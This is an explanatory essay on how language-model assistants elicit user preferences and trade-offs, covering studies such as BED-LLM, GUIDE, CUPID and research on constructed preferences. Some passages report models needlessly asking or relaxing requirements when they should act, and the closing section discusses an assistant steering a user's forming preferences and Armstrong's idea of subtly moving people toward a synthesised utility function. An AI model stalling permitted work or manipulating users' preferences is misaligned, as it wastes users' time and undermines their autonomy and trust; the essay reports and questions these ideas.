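In conversation, users can name an attribute that the system's questions leave out. A driving assistant that asks only about speed and safety, for example, would never learn that winding roads make a passenger carsick unless the passenger could say so. Users can also state a condition ("I only mind the speed when it's icy") or give the reason for a choice ("I took C because it avoids the tunnel"). Language models make it practical to ask for answers like these and turn them into numbers a program can use.

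*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes an early system for booking flights. It estimated how much weight a user gave to features such as price and carrier from the way they phrased each request, then used those weights to choose among flights they had not discussed. The features came from a fixed list. Newer systems also let the language model write the questions, and some add to the list of features during the conversation.

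### Choosing what to ask

A language model that a designer simply tells to find out what someone wants will ask plausible questions, but many of them reveal little. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, add a procedure for choosing among them:

1. The language model writes a varied set of guesses about the user, such as short profiles of their tastes.
2. It discards guesses that conflict with the user's earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely.
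3. It proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question, it estimates how a person who fits each guess would answer.
5. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain, records the answer and starts again.

The gain is the same quantity as in the previous section, but the system calculates it from the uncertainty about the answer:

gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer for a person who fits a given guess.

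Suppose the driving assistant thinks its passenger is equally likely to be hurried or nervous.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy for a known type of passenger | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to arrive alive? | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Do you like ice cream? | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Would you take a riskier road to save ten minutes? | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |

The last row assumes that 90% of hurried passengers and 10% of nervous ones would say yes. Several earlier methods used only the first entropy, so they would rate the ice cream question as highly as the one about the risky road.

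Choudhury and colleagues first tested the method on 20 Questions. GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals with it, compared with 45 without it. Across all the models and categories they tried, the success rate rose by an average of 37.4 percentage points. They then gave the system five questions to learn someone's taste in films, using 200 written profiles. Its recommendations earned higher ratings than those from simple prompting, but the advantage was smaller than in the game. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may benefit less from the method.

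Another approach is to train the model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a complete profile of a person's film tastes and remove one item at a time, beginning with the most specific. At each step, a language model writes a question that would recover the removed item. A smaller model then learns to produce that question from what remains of the profile. Because the general items are removed last, the trained model asks about genres first, then about details such as directors and special effects. After up to ten questions, the recovered profile overlapped with the true one by 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 before training.

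Even a complete profile can leave out the trade-off, for instance if it lists only "likes fast trips" and "likes safe trips".

In both studies, a language model played the user and was given the correct profile. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes explicit the assumption that users know what they want by telling its simulated user, "You know what you meant". A real passenger may never have thought about icy roads, or may find two trips impossible to compare. The tests therefore show that the questions can extract preferences already written down, but they are weak evidence that people could answer the same questions about preferences they have not put into words.

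### Keeping track of the answers

Good questions help little if the system loses track of the answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often made guesses that contradicted earlier answers, and that the problem grew as the conversation got longer. When they removed the step that discards such guesses, GPT-4o identified 25 animals instead of 93.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried to train this skill directly by having models imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the simulated user gives each of these a fixed weight. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that language models without special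 training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

An October 2026 follow-up by Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, compared three versions of the same model. The version trained to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations agreed with that assistant 84% of the time on new cases. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained version did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

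Imitating an ideal assistant that sometimes guesses wrong works better than learning from the correct answers, probably because the assistant's recommendations are more consistent examples. After one or two choices, many sets of weights still fit, so the user's next choice depends partly on information the model doesn't have, while the assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far.

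Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained linear probes to recover the ideal assistant's probabilities from each model's internal activity. The probes worked better on the model that had imitated the ideal assistant. When the researchers copied the imitating model's internal estimates into the model trained on true choices, that model's recommendations moved closer to the ideal, though not as close as the imitating model's. When the imitating model disagreed with the ideal assistant, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice over the third.

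The main results come from Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how well the largest current models keep track. They also concern users whose preferences fit a weighted sum, and the preferences of the user in the running example do not.

### Combining remarks, rules and choices

A conversation produces several kinds of evidence, and a system needs a way to set how much each should count. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses all of it to update one estimate. The system keeps 200 candidate sets of attribute weights, each with a probability. When a user chooses between two options, the candidates that predicted the choice become more probable. When a user makes a free-text statement, a language model scores how strongly it supports each attribute and in which direction, and the system uses these scores to adjust the probabilities by a limited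 amount. Users can also state soft rules, which penalise options that break them, or hard rules, which exclude those options.

Suppose the driving assistant assigns equal probability to four possible weights on speed: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The passenger says, "I'm usually in a hurry", and the assistant doubles the odds of the two higher weights. The passenger then picks trip A over trip B. If people choose wrongly 10% of the time, the assistant multiplies the probabilities of the two lower weights by 0.9 and those of the two higher weights by 0.1.

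| Weight on speed | At the start | After the remark | After the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 33% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 33% | 9% |

The remark counts as evidence, but a clear choice can outweigh it. If the passenger adds "never below 4 for safety", the assistant can rule out trip B without changing its estimate of the weights.

GUIDE can also add attributes during the conversation if it has data to measure them. If the passenger complains about bends, the assistant can use the remark only if its map records how winding each road is. A new attribute can also let a weighted sum represent a preference for balance. Tiwari and colleagues represent an investor who wants balance by adding a feature that is highest for an even split between shares and bonds. If the user in the driving example says, "I want something in between", the assistant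 could add a balance attribute equal to the lower of the speed and safety scores. It would be 3 for trips A and B and 6 for C. With a weight of 1 on each of the three attributes, A and B score 15 and C scores 18, so C now comes first.

The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing among 75 portfolios. After one question, GUIDE's average regret was 0.278, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90% below either earlier system. Much of the early advantage came from the search for relevant attributes and from survey data about real investors, which gave GUIDE sensible starting estimates.

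Mixing kinds of question became a disadvantage later on. For two of the simulated investors, GUIDE's regret fell quickly and then fluctuated, while a version that asked only for comparisons after finding the attributes ended up with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a late question of a different kind can disturb an estimate that is already good. They have not yet tested the system with people, and their simulated investors judged portfolios by a weighted sum, as GUIDE does.

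Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, give remarks a smaller role. Their system helps a person choose a language model. In each round, the person compares answers from two models and may add a remark such as "I need a cheap model". Another language model marks which of the available models fit the remark, and the system adds a bonus to those models' scores when choosing which two to show next. The bonus is capped and depends on how far apart the current scores are. The estimate of what the person values still comes from the comparisons.

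Suppose the driving assistant scores trip A at 8, C at 7 and B at 6. The user says "too slow", and the assistant adds 1.2 to the scores of the two faster trips, B and C. C now ranks first at 8.2, while B reaches only 7.2. If the assistant had interpreted the remark fully, it might have chosen B immediately.

In tests with 20 simulated users, CUPID always found a suitable model, with or without remarks. The remarks mainly reduced the number of rounds needed, which averaged 1 to 2.4 across four set-ups with remarks and 1.6 to 4.2 without them. When Nguyen and colleagues made the remarks misleading, repetitive or meaningless, the models CUPID chose still scored about 79 out of 100 on a mathematics test, compared with 72 and 59 for two methods that used no remarks.

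A study with 51 people also compared CUPID with a rival system that ignored cost. Participants, who did not know which system had picked which model, rated the quality of CUPID's choices as similar or better, and those choices were cheaper. The advantage was larger when people had only a vague idea of what they wanted. Because the study compared whole systems, it did not measure how much the remarks contributed.

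### Finding out which difference mattered

The options people choose between usually differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, not a university that comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard Bradley-Terry model lacks this background knowledge, so if it represents each option as a list of thousands of numbers, it treats every difference between the lists as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

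Language models do have some of this common sense, since they can suggest sensible reasons for a choice when asked. Wojtowicz and colleagues use those reasons to build a short list of named dimensions:

1. They sample pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. It condenses the reasons into a small number of dimensions, with a name and a description of both ends. For films, these include emotional depth and action intensity.
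4. It compares options on each dimension, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores.
5. A regression finds the combination of the original numbers that best predicts each set of scores.

The system then learns one weight per dimension from a person's choices. With ten dimensions, it learns ten weights instead of the 4,096 it would need for the original numbers.

The named dimensions also let the system show people what it has inferred. After each choice, it displays the three dimensions on which the options differed most and suggests what the choice implies about each. In one version, the user affirms or removes each suggestion. In another, they can move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The system averages these responses into a target for each weight and minimises

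Bradley-Terry loss + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) + (μ/2) × (sum of squared distances from the targets).

The constant λ keeps the weights small, and μ sets how strongly the user's corrections count. A removed suggestion counts as zero in the average. If a user affirms a value of 0.8 for emotional depth twice and removes it twice, the target is 0.4 before final rescaling.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and an analysis plan published in advance. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people picked which of two films they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices. Participants expressed their own preferences, unlike those in the studies of corrections and feature explanations described earlier, so there were no correct answers to compare against. The researchers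 measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been given.

| What participants did | Comparison model | Gain in accuracy, dilemmas | Gain in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chose | Ten random dimensions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Affirmed or removed inferences | Named dimensions, choices only | +4.5 points (effect size 0.39) | −0.7 points (−0.08) |
| Moved inferences on a five-level scale | Named dimensions, choices only | +2.3 points (0.17) | +2.6 points (0.24) |

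The effect size is the average gain divided by how much the gain varied between people. All the improvements were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. The named dimensions helped most. Feedback on the inferences added 4.5 points, which is slightly under one extra correct prediction in 20 choices. That feedback was most useful early on, when the system had seen few choices.

Participants also compared two summaries of their preferences, one that used their feedback and one that didn't, and preferred the one with feedback in both experiments. Even the film viewers who had affirmed or removed inferences preferred it, although their feedback had not improved the predictions. They also rated the predictions of the model with feedback as more accurate.

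This result supports the objection that people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. A viewer may sincerely agree that they love emotional depth and then pick the action film. They may also like a summary because it repeats what they have just told the system. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that the system has understood them, and a designer should check the system's inferences against the user's later choices.

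The wording of an inference can also hide a trade-off. If the driving user picks C over A, which is slower but safer, a system of this kind might suggest that the user likes speed and isn't keen on safety. The user would remove the second suggestion, because they care about safety and only gave some up for speed. Removing it would move the weight on safety towards zero, when it should be positive. On the five-level scale, the user could change the suggestion to "like", but still couldn't tell the system how much safety a point of speed is worth. A better suggestion would state the exchange, for instance, "At this level of safety, you would give up three points of safety for three points of speed."

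### When to ask, relax a requirement or act

Each question takes time and attention, so an assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth the effort. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory:

value of a question = expected score of the best choice after the answer − expected score of the best choice now.

The system asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts without asking. Suppose the driving assistant uses a weighted sum, has narrowed the weight on speed to two equally likely numbers, and could learn which is right by asking.

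| Possible weights on speed | Expected score without asking | Expected score after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 6 (any of the three trips) | 7.8 (A or B, depending on the answer) | 1.8 |
| 0.6 or 0.8 | 7.2 (trip B) | 7.2 (trip B either way) | 0 |

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.5, the assistant should ask in the first case and act without asking in the second. If the passenger is late and the penalty is 2, the assistant should act without asking in both cases.

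Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities and simulate the possible answers. They tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The rule considers one question at a time, so it can stop too early if two questions would be useful only together. It also requires the user's effort in answering a question to be measured in the same units as the quality of the trip. This means choosing a trade-off rate between effort and a better result, which the researchers set in these experiments. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses an optimisation program, rather than a model's own estimates, to calculate how much regret could result if a fact stayed unknown.

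Sometimes no question about preferences can help. If the user insists on at least 8 for both speed and safety, none of the three trips qualifies, and the assistant has to suggest relaxing a requirement. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, distinguish three situations:

| Situation | Correct response | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| One option is acceptable under every possible preference | Act | The weight on speed is 0.6 or 0.8, so take B |
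| Each possible preference has an acceptable option, but no option suits them all | Ask | The weight is 0.2 or 0.8, so ask whether the user prefers A or B |
| No option meets the requirements | Propose the cheapest permitted change | Lower both minimums from 8 to 6 and take C |

In the last row, accepting C means lowering the minimums by a total of 4 points, while accepting either A or B means lowering them by 5. If every point matters equally, C requires the smallest change. But a real user might mind losing a point of safety more than a point of speed, so the assistant would again need a trade-off rate.

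Li and colleagues tested four language models on 4,320 tasks, including scheduling meetings and choosing apartments. The tasks came in pairs that looked alike, but the model should act in one and ask or propose a change in the other. Many tasks involved a group's preferences, so the results are evidence about how models reason with missing information, not about conflict among one person's preferences.

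GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it had enough information and should have acted. Its error rate was 14% on those tasks and less than 1% on tasks where it needed to ask or relax something. Similarly, 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors were on tasks where it should have acted. The benchmark doesn't explain why the models ask or relax something when they should act. Training may contribute in some systems. Cursor's Composer, for example, learned to ask questions to avoid penalties for risky edits.

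Clearer instructions reduced the errors. On half the tasks, the researchers specified exactly what each kind of response had to contain, and GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. It reached 97.6% when they also required evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 85.7% to 90.6% and then to 94.2%. A driving assistant could use the same check by listing the best trip for each trade-off it still considers possible and asking the passenger only if the trips differ.

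## Whether there is a settled trade-off to find

Elicitation methods assume that the user already has a trade-off rate and that the right questions will reveal it. The user in the running example has one, because a fixed rule (speed multiplied by safety) determines every answer. A real passenger may work out part of the answer only when asked. Psychologists call such a preference constructed. If the rate depends on how the assistant asks, two careful methods can produce different rates for the same person, and asking more questions of either kind won't settle which to use.

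### Choosing and matching

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). In one problem, people considered two road-safety programmes for Israel, where traffic accidents were killing about 600 people a year.

| Programme | Expected deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

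Programme X costs $55 million, which is $43 million more than programme Y, and prevents 70 more deaths, at about $614,000 per additional death prevented. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked X, so they apparently thought that preventing a death was worth at least that much. Another group did a matching task, filling in a missing cost to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% gave a figure that implied a preference for X. Someone who sets X's cost at $40 million, for example, is willing to pay $28 million more than Y costs to prevent 70 more deaths, or $400,000 each, and should therefore prefer Y when X costs $55 million.

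The usual explanation is the prominence effect. When people choose, they tend to pick the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, partly because that choice is easier to defend. Matching makes them think about amounts of both attributes, which gives the less important one more influence.

The two groups contained different people, as in the matching experiment described earlier. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, put both questions to the same people. Participants imagined setting health policy. In one scenario, two cancer treatments differed only in risk and price. One killed 1% of patients during treatment and cost a million Swedish kronor per patient. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the price that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey, they saw both treatments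 with their own price filled in and had to choose one. A second scenario, about slipped discs, involved a 2% risk of paralysis.

If the prices had marked a true point of indifference, choices should have split about evenly. Instead, nearly everyone took the safer treatment.

| Participants | Chose the safer cancer treatment | Chose the safer disc treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish public | 90% of 660 | 94% of 844 |
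| Specialists in health-care priorities | 81% of 107 | 86% of 113 |

These percentages exclude 46% of the 1,217 members of the public who took part, because the price they gave for the safer cancer treatment was no higher than the price of the riskier one. The preregistered plan required this exclusion. Everyone also did the matching task first, and seeing the figure of a million kronor may have lowered the prices they gave. The experiment is still strong evidence that one person can give incompatible answers to the two questions, and that expertise only slightly reduces the gap.

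In driving, safety is probably the prominent attribute. An assistant that learned a passenger's rate by matching would then tend to offer faster, riskier trips than the passenger would pick from a list.

Some other reported effects of this kind have not held up. In 1993 Shafir reported that an option with striking good and bad features did better against a bland alternative when people had to choose an option than when they had to reject one. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated the study with 1,026 people and found no consistent support for the effect. A designer therefore has to check which changes of wording affect people's answers.

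### Putting off the decision

A passenger who keeps postponing a choice might find the trade-off hard. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) used problems such as one about a one-day sale of CD players to argue that conflict makes people more likely to delay.

| Players on sale | Share who preferred to wait |
|---|---|
| A popular model for $99 | 34% |
| The same model, and a top-of-the-range one for $169 | 46% |
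| The same model, and a worse one for $105 | 24% |

In Tversky and Shafir's study, adding a second good CD player to the options made more people choose to wait. That could not happen if people simply bought whenever a player was worth more to them than waiting. Tversky and Shafir concluded that having to trade quality against price put some people off buying at all.

Later evidence is much less favourable. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) re-examined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 people, some exact and some with new materials. The results cast doubt on whether the effect can be reproduced, and the researchers call for more work to find a robust version. People do put off choices, as the experiments with optional answers showed, but the replications suggest that hesitation doesn't reliably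 show its cause. The driving assistant therefore shouldn't treat a slow reply as proof that speed and safety are in conflict.

### Attributes that people ignore

People can also answer without considering every attribute, which economists call attribute non-attendance. Economists often estimate what people would pay for something like cleaner water by showing them options that differ in several attributes, including cost, and inferring the weight of each attribute from their choices. They normally assume that people considered every attribute.

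Lew and Whitehead, in *Attribute Non-Attendance as an Information Processing Strategy in Stated Preference Choice Experiments*, trace the first direct studies of ignored attributes to 2005. In one of them, Hensher, Rose and Greene interviewed people about commuting trips, then asked which attributes they had ignored. Setting the weights of each person's ignored attributes to zero lowered the estimates of what commuters would pay. Researchers have since developed ways to identify ignored attributes without asking, either by inferring them from the pattern of a person's choices or by tracking the person's eyes.

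The estimates change because a trade-off rate is one weight divided by another. Suppose a group of passengers value a point of speed and a point of safety equally, but overlook safety in 30% of their answers. A model that assumes they always consider both will estimate the weight on safety at very roughly 0.7 of its true value, so a point of speed will appear to be worth about 1.4 points of safety.

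Inattention on this scale is common in surveys. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, cite a review of 32 articles. On average, 47% of respondents considered every attribute and 30% ignored cost, although the share ignoring cost ranged from zero to 78%. They then reanalysed two surveys with a model in which each respondent considers either all the attributes or none.

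| | Restoring an estuary in Florida | Charter fishing trips |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 906 | 485 |
| Estimated share who ignored everything | 24% | 45% |
| Change in the weight on cost | 50% larger | 57% larger |
| Change in what people would pay | 15% to 20% less for every feature | 14% to 27% more for most catch limits, 26% less for one, 20% less for a full-day trip |

In the estuary survey, the weight on cost grew more than the other weights, so people turned out to be willing to pay less. In the fishing survey, some other weights grew even more than the weight on cost. Petrolia and Hwang, in *Accounting for Attribute Non-Attendance in Three Previously-Published Choice Studies*, likewise found changes with no consistent direction. A designer who suspects inattention therefore can't just raise or lower the rate by a standard amount. Hindsley and colleagues found that three-quarters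 of 70 choice experiments published in six leading journals between 2021 and 2025 didn't mention the problem.

Researchers dispute how much of this is inattention. Lew and Whitehead report a 2010 study in which people who said they had ignored an attribute still gave it some weight, usually less than other people did. Hess, Stathopoulos and Campbell (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that a common statistical method does not reliably separate inattention from low weight. The method allows each weight only two values, zero and one other number, so it may classify someone who cares a little as having paid no attention. The same ambiguity arose when the driving assistant's user said "too slow" and did not mention safety.

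All these surveys pool many respondents, so they are evidence of how inattention distorts an estimate, not of any one person's trade-offs. They do suggest that the questions cause some of the inattention. In another study that Lew and Whitehead describe, people reported ignoring more attributes when the questions were more complex. An assistant may therefore get a different trade-off if it asks a passenger to compare two lists of six outcomes than if it varies two outcomes at a time.

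### Measuring a rate or creating one

All of this evidence is compatible with settled preferences, because a passenger could have a stable trade-off rate that each way of asking measures with its own errors. In the heart-allocation experiment by Zilberstein and colleagues, weights learned from a person's comparisons predicted most of that person's later answers. This seems to support settled preferences, but the later questions had the same form as the earlier ones, so someone who made up a rate in the same way every time would be just as predictable.

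A more telling test would be to learn a rate from one kind of question and use it to predict answers to another. Persson and colleagues' experiment in effect did this. The matching answers predicted an even split, but more than 80% of the choices went one way. A defender of stable preferences can reply that matching is biased and that researchers should correct for the bias. But that correction requires a known true value, and researchers can only compare the answers with answers to other questions, which have biases of their own.

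The opposing view is that asking people for a trade-off rate partly creates it. Bettman, Luce and Payne, cited by Lew and Whitehead, argue that people often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only limited information, so they construct preferences in different ways as the need arises. If so, no method of asking is neutral, and designers have to justify the one they use. Persson and colleagues regard the pull towards the safer treatment as a bias, because money spent on that treatment cannot pay for anyone else's care. A patient might reply that people take a risk of death as seriously as they should when choosing, but too lightly when filling in a price. This disagreement cannot be settled with the data, because both sides expect the same answers and disagree about which ones should count.

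One possible justification is that the question should resemble the decision. If the passenger will pick a trip from a list, the assistant should learn from choices between trips. This makes its predictions accurate, but it also carries the prominence effect into every recommendation, and a passenger may later regret all the time spent on slow roads.

The way a question is asked can shape preferences only to a limited extent, however. Almost nobody in the CD-player problem bought the worse model for $105, and no form of question is likely to make many people prefer a trip that is both slower and more dangerous. The evidence best fits a moderate position, that a person's values rule out many trade-off rates and how the question is asked influences where the answer falls within the remaining range. Aumann describes the same condition in his example of someone with only a rough preference between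 cocoa and a gamble.

### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people construct preferences and ask what they construct them from. A system that learns only which option ranks higher, and not why, has little to go on when the user meets an unfamiliar option. Reasons draw on richer concepts, such as health, honesty or helpfulness, which describe a thing and judge it at the same time. The researchers propose modelling a decision in three steps:

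1. Evaluate. The person judges each option separately on each value that matters, for instance how reckless a trip is and whether it gets them there on time.
2. Commensurate. They weigh these judgments against each other, in a way that depends on the situation. Some pairs of options may remain unranked.
3. Decide. They act on the resulting ranking, even if it is incomplete.

This separates how risky a passenger thinks a trip is from how much that risk matters to them, which a learned weight combines. The same passenger may judge trip B equally risky on the way to a hospital and on a Sunday outing, but weigh the risk differently. Knowing the reason can also remove the conflict. If "too slow" meant that the passenger was late to collect a child from school, the assistant could keep the safety of trip A and suggest leaving ten minutes earlier. It could not have arrived at that suggestion from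 any trade-off rate between speed and safety.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant, because they change over time and between contexts. They want it to follow standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For the driving assistant, the standards of a competent driver would exclude the trip marked (10, 0.75), even if a badly chosen question had produced a rate that favoured it.

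Standards of this kind can leave open which option is best. A competent driver could take either trip A or trip C, and which is better depends on the passenger. People also disagree about what makes a good assistant, so relying on standards moves some of the conflict from the user's preferences to the negotiation over them. The researchers allow that reward learning may suit narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other, and planning routes for one passenger may well be such a task. Their argument is stronger for an assistant that also advises the passenger on choices where it may be unclear how to rank the options. Their own example is whether to emigrate from a poor democracy to a rich country without political freedom.

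### Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences

The researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from similar doubts but draws the opposite conclusion, that the system should build a single utility function from whatever fragments the person has, which he calls partial preferences. Each one compares two situations the person has in mind that differ only in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. A considered answer to a hard question usually combines several partial preferences.

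For each comparison, his early method gave the better outcome half a point, the worse one minus half a point, and every other outcome zero, then added up the scores. *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a person holds five equally strong partial preferences among the outcomes J, K, L, M and N: J over K, J over L, K over L, K over M, and K over N.

| Outcome | Score from adding | Score from the revised method |
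|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 2/3 |
| K | 1 | 0 |
| L | −1 | −2/3 |
| M | −1/2 | −1 |
| N | −1/2 | −1 |

Adding gives J and K equal scores, although the person preferred J when comparing them directly. K gained a point by beating M and N, while J's missing comparisons with those two counted as zeros, as if J belonged halfway between K and M. If the person also preferred K to some sixth outcome, K would rise to 1.5 and overtake J. The method also counts some information twice. With only "J over K" and "K over L", the gap between J and L is 1. Including "J over L", which already follows from the other two, doubles the gap to 2.

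The revised method leaves missing comparisons out. A partial preference of strength w now asks for a gap of w between its two outcomes, and the method looks for the scores that minimise the total penalty, where each preference contributes

penalty = w × (w − actual gap)².

In the example, the target gap for every preference is 1. M and N each sit exactly 1 below K, so they add no penalty. The preferences among J, K and L can't all meet this target, because gaps of 1 from J to K and from K to L make a gap of 2 from J to L. The best compromise spreads the error evenly, with gaps of 2/3 from J to K and from K to L and a gap of 4/3 from J to L, for a total penalty of 1/3. J now ranks above K, and adding more outcomes that K beats would not change that.

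The revised method still needs an assumption about outcomes that no chain of comparisons connects. Armstrong gives every connected group the same average score because, he says, nothing currently known distinguishes the groups. This can rank a worse outcome above a better one. Suppose the driving user prefers (9, 9) to (8, 9) and, on another day, (4, 4) to (3, 4). The two groups are unconnected, so (8, 9) scores −0.5 and (4, 4) scores 0.5, although (8, 9) is better on both attributes. Armstrong met the same difficulty with an invented robot that sorts objects from a conveyor belt. The robot preferred that objects not move along the belt and out of the room, but for one kind of object it had no preference between the belt and the floor. Common sense suggests values from 0 down to −4 along the belt. The method gave values from 2 down to −2, so the robot got a positive score for leaving an object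 at the start of the belt.

A harder problem for the driving assistant is that the trade-off depends on how strongly the user holds each preference. If partial preferences vary one thing at a time, "too slow" means that (4, 9) is better than (3, 9), and "too risky" means that (9, 4) is better than (9, 3). The two statements no longer contradict each other, but they don't determine how much safety a point of speed is worth. For that, the user would have to report the strengths of both preferences on a common scale, and the answer is likely to depend on the question for the same reasons as before. Armstrong also uses strength to mean both the size of the gap and the importance of getting it right. He thinks that these generally go together in people, but they can differ, for instance when a passenger is quite certain of a very slight preference.

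Commenters on Armstrong's wider research programme have questioned whether a utility function is the right thing to build. One pointed out that once a designer has chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong answered that people have no consistent preferences, so the aim is a good approximation that covers the contradictions. His examples use invented agents and don't show how well people would recognise themselves in the result.

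### Asking when the answer depends on the question

If different questions can produce different rates, an assistant should ask in more than one form and keep the answers separate. Suppose it asks a new passenger what safety score would make a trip with a speed of 8 as good as trip C, which is rated 6 for both speed and safety. The passenger says 4.5, which means giving up 1.5 points of safety for two points of speed, or 0.75 per point. When the assistant later offers real choices between such trips and C, the passenger keeps choosing C until the faster trip's safety reaches 5.5, which implies a rate of only 0.25. The assistant can report both rates and check which decisions depend on the difference.

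| Trip offered instead of C | Safety given up | At a rate of 0.25 | At a rate of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 5.7) | 0.3 | Better than C | Better than C |
| (8, 5) | 1 | Worse than C | Better than C |
| (8, 4) | 2 | Worse than C | Worse than C |

Only the (8, 5) trip needs more thought. Averaging the rates to 0.5 would make it exactly as good as C, which neither of the passenger's answers supports. In the simulated tests of GUIDE, a late question of a different kind sometimes made a good estimate worse, which is another reason to keep the two rates separate. Researchers have clearly shown that different forms of question can produce conflicting answers, but Persson and colleagues did not test whether people are happier with decisions based on both forms.

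Working with a range of trade-offs is better established in mathematics than in practice with people. Boutilier and colleagues' regret methods handle ranges well in simulation, but those ranges represent what the system has yet to learn, so further questions narrow them. When a range arises because two ways of asking give different answers, further questions may not narrow it.

For the (8, 5) trip, the assistant could show the passenger both answers and let them revise either one. The passenger may decide that 4.5 was a careless figure, or that they have been choosing too cautiously. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a similar approach by letting people edit a system's inferences, which improved its predictions in most cases, but the participants corrected statements about what they liked rather than rates of exchange. Persson and colleagues' participants could not reconcile their two answers,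 so we don't know whether they would have changed the price, changed the choice or defended both.

Steering is the hardest of these problems to avoid, because every question gives the user some starting point. Persson and colleagues always gave the price of the riskier treatment and left the other blank. An assistant could sometimes give the speed and ask for the safety, and sometimes do the reverse, so that the given figure's influence at least works in both directions. It could also vary which trip comes first. Such precautions are standard in surveys, but they only balance out influences that the designer has thought of. They also don't remove an assistant's incentive to steer. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction can gain, while the user is still forming a view, by asking questions that lead the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

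Armstrong has suggested that if a synthesised utility function were known to be safe, designers might want the AI to move people subtly towards it, because people tend to reject any machine's account of their true preferences. A commenter replied that people should be free to rebel and to change the function, and that anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. The reply is stronger if preferences are partly constructed, because objecting to the assistant's account of their preferences may be part of how a passenger forms them.
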